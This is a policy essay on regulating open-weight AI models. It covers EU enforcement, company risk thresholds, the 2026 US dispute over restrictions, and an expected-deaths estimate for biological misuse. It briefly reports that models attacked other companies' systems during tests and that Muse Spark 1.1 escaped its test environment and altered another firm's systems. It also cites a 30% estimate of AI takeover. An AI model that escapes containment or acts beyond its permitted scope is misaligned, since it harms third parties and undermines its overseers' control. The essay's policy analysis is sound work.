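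A stage of a release is useful only if something improves before the next one. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, which is awkward because Z.ai is judging its own conduct. The delay allowed for some testing, yet the published model refused none of Irregular's attack tasks. If a model needs the yellow zone's controls in the first week, the developer should be able to explain why it no longer needs them in the third. Finished software repairs or new evidence that the danger was smaller than expected would be good reasons, but the passing of time would not be.

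Another part of the framework fits badly with the lower threshold. Tse and colleagues recommend the most thorough checks for open-weight models that surpass the best closed models, and lighter checks for those well below them. This saves effort, but the best closed models keep improving, so an open-weight model could be far behind them and still be able to help someone build a weapon. Tse and colleagues also tell developers to review whether small increases have added up, but that review would need a fixed standard to be of much use.

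### The thresholds companies set for themselves

The EU Code and SB 53 leave developers to write their own thresholds, so the companies' policies determine much of what the rules mean in practice. The table shows the policies of four large developers as of 2025. "Watched" means the company said it was studying the danger but had set no formal threshold.

| Danger | OpenAI (April) | Anthropic (May) | Google DeepMind (September) | Meta (February) |
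|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Watched | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Watched | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Separate, lower threshold for open weights | No | No | No | No |

Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic has since adopted the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds, and Meta has replaced its policy with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

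All four companies covered biological and chemical weapons, and three had formal thresholds for cyberattack. They disagreed most about manipulation, which is harder to test for and to distinguish from legitimate persuasion such as advertising. The EU Code still requires every signatory to assess it.

None of the four had adopted a lower threshold for open weights. For gpt-oss, OpenAI kept its ordinary High threshold but retrained the model before measuring it, which partly addresses the same problem. Meta's 2025 policy had the clearest limit on release. Under that policy, Meta could not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack until it had reduced the risk.

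### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. According to the law firm WSGR's alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to models for its own tests, require a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

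Until August, the European Commission had to rely on companies' goodwill for access to their models. In the spring, it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without getting to test it, although Britain's AI Security Institute already had, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The AI Office began by sending companies letters requesting information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Mätzler's company represents AI developers in dealings with the office, so his date may be more accurate. Some letters were about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Mondaq reports that others, sent to more than 30 companies,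 covered copyright and summaries of training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead links the figure of 30 to safety, and reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission did not publish the recipients' names.

The Commission's tone sharpened after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked other companies during tests. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said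 investigations could follow and admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

By late November, the Commission was still gathering information and had announced no fine or recall. The best-known cases all involved closed models. An open-weight model would be harder to enforce the rules against. The Commission could order the developer to take the files down and press hosting sites to do the same, but it could not recall the copies on people's own machines, so its power to intervene is most effective before publication.

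In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen says that today's risks are mainly in cybersecurity and that biological weapons are a more serious worry for the future. She also thinks a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

### Whether any rule forbids release

None of these rules bans open weights as such or names a capability that automatically makes publication illegal. SB 53 requires disclosure and makes large companies follow their own frameworks. The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework would suspend the release of a red-zone model, but nobody can enforce it.

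The EU comes closest to a ban, though a conditional one. The AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and those who sign the Code of Practice agree not to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. The developer first judges whether the risks are acceptable, using thresholds it set itself, and the Commission can intervene if it disagrees. A company that set its thresholds too high in good faith could release a dangerous model without realizing it had done anything wrong.

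China has not filled the gap. A 2025 comparison of national rules by Özcan and colleagues found that China's applied to both open and closed models but concentrated on matters such as content, intellectual property and users' rights. According to Tse and colleagues, a Chinese standards committee has since urged developers and open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses and explain the risks. This is only a recommendation, and a list of prohibited uses is unlikely to stop people who want to misuse a model.

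### Vague thresholds and self-assessment

Critics object that the key words in these rules have no fixed meaning. The EU Code refers to "significantly" lowering barriers, and SB 53 refers to "expert-level" help. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the uplift in the Boston trial was significant, and a company that wants to release its model has a motive to decide it wasn't.

Özcan and colleagues complained in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and that outsiders could not verify whether either had followed its own policy. Meta had just released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its framework. A year later, three European research and advocacy groups made a similar complaint about the AI Act in an open letter. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and called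 on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

There is a good reason to leave the rules vague, which is that a precise threshold written in 2023 would by now refer to the wrong tests. A legal pass mark on WMDP's biology questions, for instance, would no longer distinguish one capable model from another. Developers can update their own thresholds faster than a parliament can amend a law, and the EU Code at least requires those thresholds to be measurable and justified.

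The Code also limits self-assessment. Developers must give the AI Office their complete frameworks, their test results and random samples of the model's outputs. They must normally let independent evaluators examine the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under these rules, OpenAI could not have withheld its biology thresholds from the AI Office as it withheld them from METR, though it might still have withheld them from the public. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that such concrete requirements would push the leading companies towards safer practices.

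These answers address vagueness better than they address self-assessment. Reports are useful only if someone competent reads them and repeats the important tests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter. That report found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

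Open-weight models are in one way the easiest to check, because outsiders can test them without permission once the weights are public. The Japanese AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 this way after Z.ai published the weights. But a regulator that wants to prevent a dangerous release would have to get the weights earlier, retrain the model as an attacker might, and decide before the planned release date.

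## Whether to restrict open weights: the US dispute of 2026

No US federal law requires developers to submit a model for testing before publishing its weights. In 2026, the Trump administration, Congress and much of the technology industry argued about whether and how to restrict open-weight models. Some were worried about weapons, but many were more worried about China, whose companies make most of the popular open-weight models.

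### What happened between June and November

The year's most drastic restriction applied to closed models. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign citizen access to two of its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The order covered foreigners on Anthropic's staff, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The department withdrew the order on June 30 (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

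In mid-July, the Chinese start-up Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and claimed it could rival the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and of improperly distilling American models, which means training its own model on their outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and reports circulated that the administration might ban Chinese models.

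The industry responded with two letters. On July 22, more than 200 start-ups in the Little Tech Association wrote to the government to oppose a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later, larger companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

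Reports give different numbers of signatories for the second letter because the list kept growing. The July 24 version of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 names. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on August 2, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives more than 270 as of August 3. OpenAI and Google were absent at first but signed within days, while Anthropic never signed.

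Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, tighter controls on chips, and action against large-scale distillation.

An executive order in June asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On August 4, administration officials told companies that this voluntary review would not cover open-weight models. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) described an exemption for American open models, while The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* described one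 for Chinese models.

According to Ramkumar's sources, the government asks for a model only if it is American, closed and among the best at hacking, so every open-weight model is exempt from the review. All these accounts rely on unnamed sources, because the White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

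By November, the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring American companies to disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. On November 20, two Republican House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation, with 12 recommendations. They wanted to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

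### Who stood to gain

Most of the companies stood to gain from the policy they supported. Open-weight models give Nvidia customers for its chips beyond a handful of large AI developers. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that other companies use to run such models. Start-ups get a cheap alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the venture capital firms that signed the letter own shares in start-ups. DoorDash, another signatory, told the House investigators that it had deployed several families of Chinese models.

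Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That may be slightly overstated, since Meta had begun offering its closed Muse Spark 1.1 that month. OpenAI and Google sell closed frontier models, but signing the letter did not oblige them to publish anything.

Anthropic earns its money from closed models, so cheap open-weight ones threaten its business. David Sacks, a White House adviser, and others accused the company of using safety to protect itself, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei, the company's CEO, opposed a ban on open-weight models, though he acknowledged that it would shield American AI companies from competition. However, the tests and chip controls he favours could also slow Anthropic's rivals.

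Governments have interests too. In July, when Chinese companies led the market for open-weight models, China's president, Xi Jinping, also argued for openness and against restrictions (Fortune, 2026).

These interests are a good reason to check each side's claims, but they partly cancel out. It is more useful to ask what danger each proposal would reduce.

### Misuse and rivalry with China

Amodei separated two dangers that Washington often discusses together. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States had and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger does not depend on whether the model's weights are public. He thought the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

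His second concern is misuse, including cyberattacks and biological attacks. Open weights do matter here, but the developer's nationality is irrelevant because a terrorist could use an American open-weight model as easily as a Chinese one.

The House investigators were mainly concerned with dependence on Chinese models and with what might go wrong inside the American companies that use them. In July, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) mentioned consumer platforms, business software and systems that hold sensitive personal information. Such a system could leak data or have a hidden flaw even if its model contained no information about weapons.

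American companies use these models heavily. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), a Lawfare article, cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, made up 60% of American usage on OpenRouter. This figure could understate total use because it leaves out companies that run models on their own machines, or overstate it if OpenRouter's customers are unusually keen on cheap models. American models can cost 30 times as much per word processed.

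Uren found the investigators' security case "a bit handwavy". The investigators warned that ordinary security tests might miss problems in Chinese models, but this is true of any AI system. DoorDash told them it treats everything the model produces as untrusted and puts several checks around it, which is a sensible precaution with an American model too. The case for keeping Chinese models out of a power station's controls is stronger, because a hidden flaw there could do far more damage than one in a delivery app.

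The distillation dispute is also mostly about rivalry, because copying helps Chinese companies catch up with fewer chips. It is somewhat relevant to misuse, since a copy can acquire much of the original's ability without its safeguards. But a dangerous model is dangerous to publish whether or not its developer copied another model to make it.

### The arguments in each domain

The industry letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that many independent teams will find more flaws than a few companies can. It is about cybersecurity and does not mention biological or chemical weapons.

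Opponents of restrictions have a reasonable case in cybersecurity. CNBC's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* identifies Fable 5 as the closed model whose safeguards hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in. Approving trusted defenders in advance could prevent such refusals, but managed access has another weakness. Because of the June order, any security team that depended on Fable 5 lost it overnight, for reasons unrelated to the team's conduct. No one could have cut off a team that had its own copy of an open-weight model.

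The argument works poorly for biology. Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models could let people quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example of defence is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. The claim about attack is a forecast, and most beginners in the Boston trial failed, which suggests that it was not true of the models of mid-2025. The claim about defence has much better support from the experience of Covid-19.

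In chemistry, broad access probably matters less to either side. A hospital, for example, does not need a frontier model to treat nerve agent poisoning.

The signatories also argue that openness keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. They write that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The 18 days without Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are good evidence for this, although that failure came from the government. An open-weight model also lets a customer keep its own data and change suppliers.

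However, almost all of these benefits come from ordinary abilities. A model that lacks advanced virology gives a hospital or a small company just as much independence, so concern about concentrated power is a weak objection to withholding dangerous biological knowledge. The objection is stronger in cybersecurity, because hacking skill is hard to separate from ordinary programming.

Both sides agree that a developer cannot withdraw published weights. A mistaken release is most serious in biology, where defences take longest to put in place. It is less serious in cybersecurity and chemistry, where patching software and controlling ingredients can still reduce the danger after release.

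The best argument against a national ban on open weights is that it would mainly restrict people who obey the law. Amodei wrote that bad actors "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Criminals would still download the weights that foreign developers continued to publish.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that this objection would also count against bans on guns and copyright infringement, which governments impose even though criminals ignore them. Most people who want a large model also need a site such as Hugging Face to download it from, or a cloud company's computers to run it on, and many of these are subject to American law. Even if people kept sharing a dangerous model illegally, it would at least be harder to find.

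He is right that an imperfect ban can reduce harm, but guns are a poor comparison because smugglers have to move each one, while copying a file takes almost no effort. Copyright is a closer comparison, and piracy has survived decades of enforcement. The effect of an imperfect ban also varies by domain. Halving the number of criminals with a strong hacking model would probably prevent many attacks, but a ban on a model that could help start a pandemic would fail if one capable group kept a copy.

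### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

A year before Amodei's reply, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025), he estimated that publishing the weights of such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed, well-guarded models had that ability.

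An expected number of deaths is an average over all possible outcomes. In most years the models would cause no deaths, but once every few centuries they would help cause a pandemic that killed tens of millions.

Greenblatt put Covid-19's toll at about 30 million deaths and thought open-weight models at this level would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". At 0.1%, that is 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an added chance of about 0.33% a year or an average toll of 100 million. Greenblatt noted that rare pandemics much worse than Covid-19 raise the average and that one attack could inspire others. These factors might explain the difference, but he did not show the calculation.

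The table shows the expected deaths per year for other values of the two inputs.

| Added chance of a pandemic each year | If it kills 3 million | If it kills 30 million | If it kills 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 300 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.33% | about 10,000 | about 100,000 | 330,000 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 300,000 | 1 million |

Doubling either input doubles the result, but the added chance is much harder to estimate. Past pandemics give some idea of how many people a new one might kill. Nobody has similar evidence about how many people want to start one, have at least a little competence, and would fail without a model's help. Greenblatt said his estimate depended heavily on this number.

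If ten people a year make a serious attempt with a model's help, and each has a 1 in 3,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills 30 million, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year. If only one person tries every ten years, the toll falls to 1,000. One reader of Greenblatt's post objected that terrorists rarely choose the most destructive methods available, while another thought 0.1% was too low. Greenblatt agreed that there are few would-be attackers, but thought a handful of slightly competent attempts would justify his figure.

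The estimate also applies only to models above the threshold. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3 could give substantial help if someone used it as effectively as possible. The results of the Boston trial make that look somewhat less likely.

Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, partly to allow for the wider economic damage of a pandemic. That puts the harm at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset it, open weights would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% to economic output, beyond what the same model would add as a closed product. He doubted that they would, so on these grounds alone he considered the release harmful.

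He nevertheless concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the deaths, because he considered AI systems taking control from humans a much larger danger. He put the chance that this will eventually happen at about 30%, and he expected perhaps 20% of humanity to die from this and other causes. Open weights let researchers outside the AI companies study how to prevent a takeover, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do.

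The comparison depends mostly on the size of that assumed danger. Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. If open weights reduced that danger by one part in 10,000, they would save 160,000 people in expectation, which would more than offset a year of Greenblatt's estimated deaths. If AI were expected to kill only 0.01% of humanity, or 800,000 people, open weights would have to remove an eighth of the danger to offset the same year.

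With Greenblatt's numbers, the answer depends almost entirely on whether open weights make a takeover slightly less or slightly more likely. He admitted that he had not fully justified his view that they make it less likely. Open weights also help outside researchers build more powerful systems, which he thought was probably bad. A reader pointed out that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open-weight models of the time and mostly worked with small ones. Greenblatt accepted that further releases might make almost no difference to safety research, which would leave very little to offset the deaths.

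His practical advice was more cautious than his conclusion. He would not campaign for releasing such models, and he thought a company that released one without an impartial outside decision would be acting aggressively. But he advised people mainly worried about AI takeover not to campaign against release. He expected to change his mind about models that could greatly speed up AI research or help develop new biological weapons.

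He also suggested ways to get some of the benefits with less risk. Filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk by half or two thirds, and better screening of DNA orders could remove most of it at this level of capability. If AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, open weights would be much less valuable for safety. This is an argument for managed access, which lets a few thousand researchers study a model without letting everyone download it.

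### The options

Washington was considering several different policies, and they address different problems.

| Option | Problem it mainly addresses | Where it could work | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests for open and closed models | Misuse | Before a developer publishes the weights | Developers beyond the reach of American law |
| Rules for hosting sites and cloud companies | Misuse | Public downloads and rented computers | Private copies and foreign hosts |
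| Export controls | Rivalry with China | Chips and unpublished weights | Weights that are already public |
| Limits on business use | Dependence and hidden flaws | Government agencies, contractors and critical infrastructure | Criminals and terrorists |
| Support for American open-weight models | Dependence | Companies that want a cheap model they can modify | Misuse, which it could make worse |

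**Testing.** Mandatory tests suit the misuse problem best because they take place while the developer can still withhold the weights. Amodei would test models for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), and would exempt weaker models. MacCarthy agrees that open-weight models should face the same tests, and adds that the government would have to ban those that fail. He mentions Muse Spark 1.1, which escaped its test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which the federal review would not cover.

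A common objection is that tests are pointless when users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can get around the safeguards on closed models too. A better answer is that testers can retrain the model first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge what an attacker could do with it. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, objects that any regulation would be out of date within 48 hours. That may be true of a law that fixes a list of tests, but a law can instead require a competent assessment and let specialists choose the tests, as the EU's rules mostly do.

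Exempting open-weight models is hard to justify on safety grounds, because they are the only models a developer can't correct after release. Exempting weak models would make more sense. The review's focus on hacking also seems too narrow, since a model could be dangerous in biology without being among the best at hacking.

American tests would not bind a company like Moonshot. Amodei thinks that tests would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate against AI-made biological weapons out of self-interest. MacCarthy would make passing the tests a condition of selling in the United States. That would give Washington some influence over a developer that sells access to its models there, but less over one that gives the weights away.

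Rules for hosting sites and cloud companies would work best in the first hours after a model's release, before copies spread, so officials would need to have tested the model before its release. The rules would also work better for huge models than for small ones that run on an ordinary computer.

American export rules generally do not cover freely available information. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May. A licence requirement can therefore affect weights only before publication. Using one to stop an American developer from publishing would probably lead to the free-speech challenge that commenters raised with NTIA in 2024. Khawam argues that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

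The most obvious measure is to restrict chips. Amodei thinks China cannot build models more powerful than America's without American chips, so he wants the US to stop selling them to China and crack down on smuggling. He says this would also indirectly reduce misuse, by making it harder to train powerful models beyond the reach of American law. But Chinese companies can also rent chips. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, Moonshot reportedly has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, and in November the Commerce Department announced a rule against remote access through data centres abroad. Such rules may delay Kimi K3's successor but would not affect K3 itself.

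Neither banning Chinese models from government systems nor the disclosure proposal for businesses would make a weapon harder to build. The government still has good reason to be selective about what runs on its own systems. An order that became public in October had already banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies, and Garbarino and Moolenaar would extend the ban to all Chinese models. The disclosure proposal is milder and relies on embarrassing businesses. It might work, since Cursor, a coding company that built a product on an earlier Kimi model, told the investigators that it might phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

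**Support for American models.** Garbarino and Moolenaar also proposed a national programme to develop American open-weight models, with public computing power and shared testing facilities. Uren considers this their best idea, because American companies will keep choosing Chinese models until they have a good alternative. A White House official told Reuters in November that the administration's policy had long been "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

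The programme would give developers "lawful access" to leading American models for use in training, which conflicts with the effort to prevent misuse because it would help open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Companies that want a cheaper model would benefit, but defenders would lose some of the few months they have to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model. The programme's testing facilities could partly make up for this if developers had to use them before publishing the weights.
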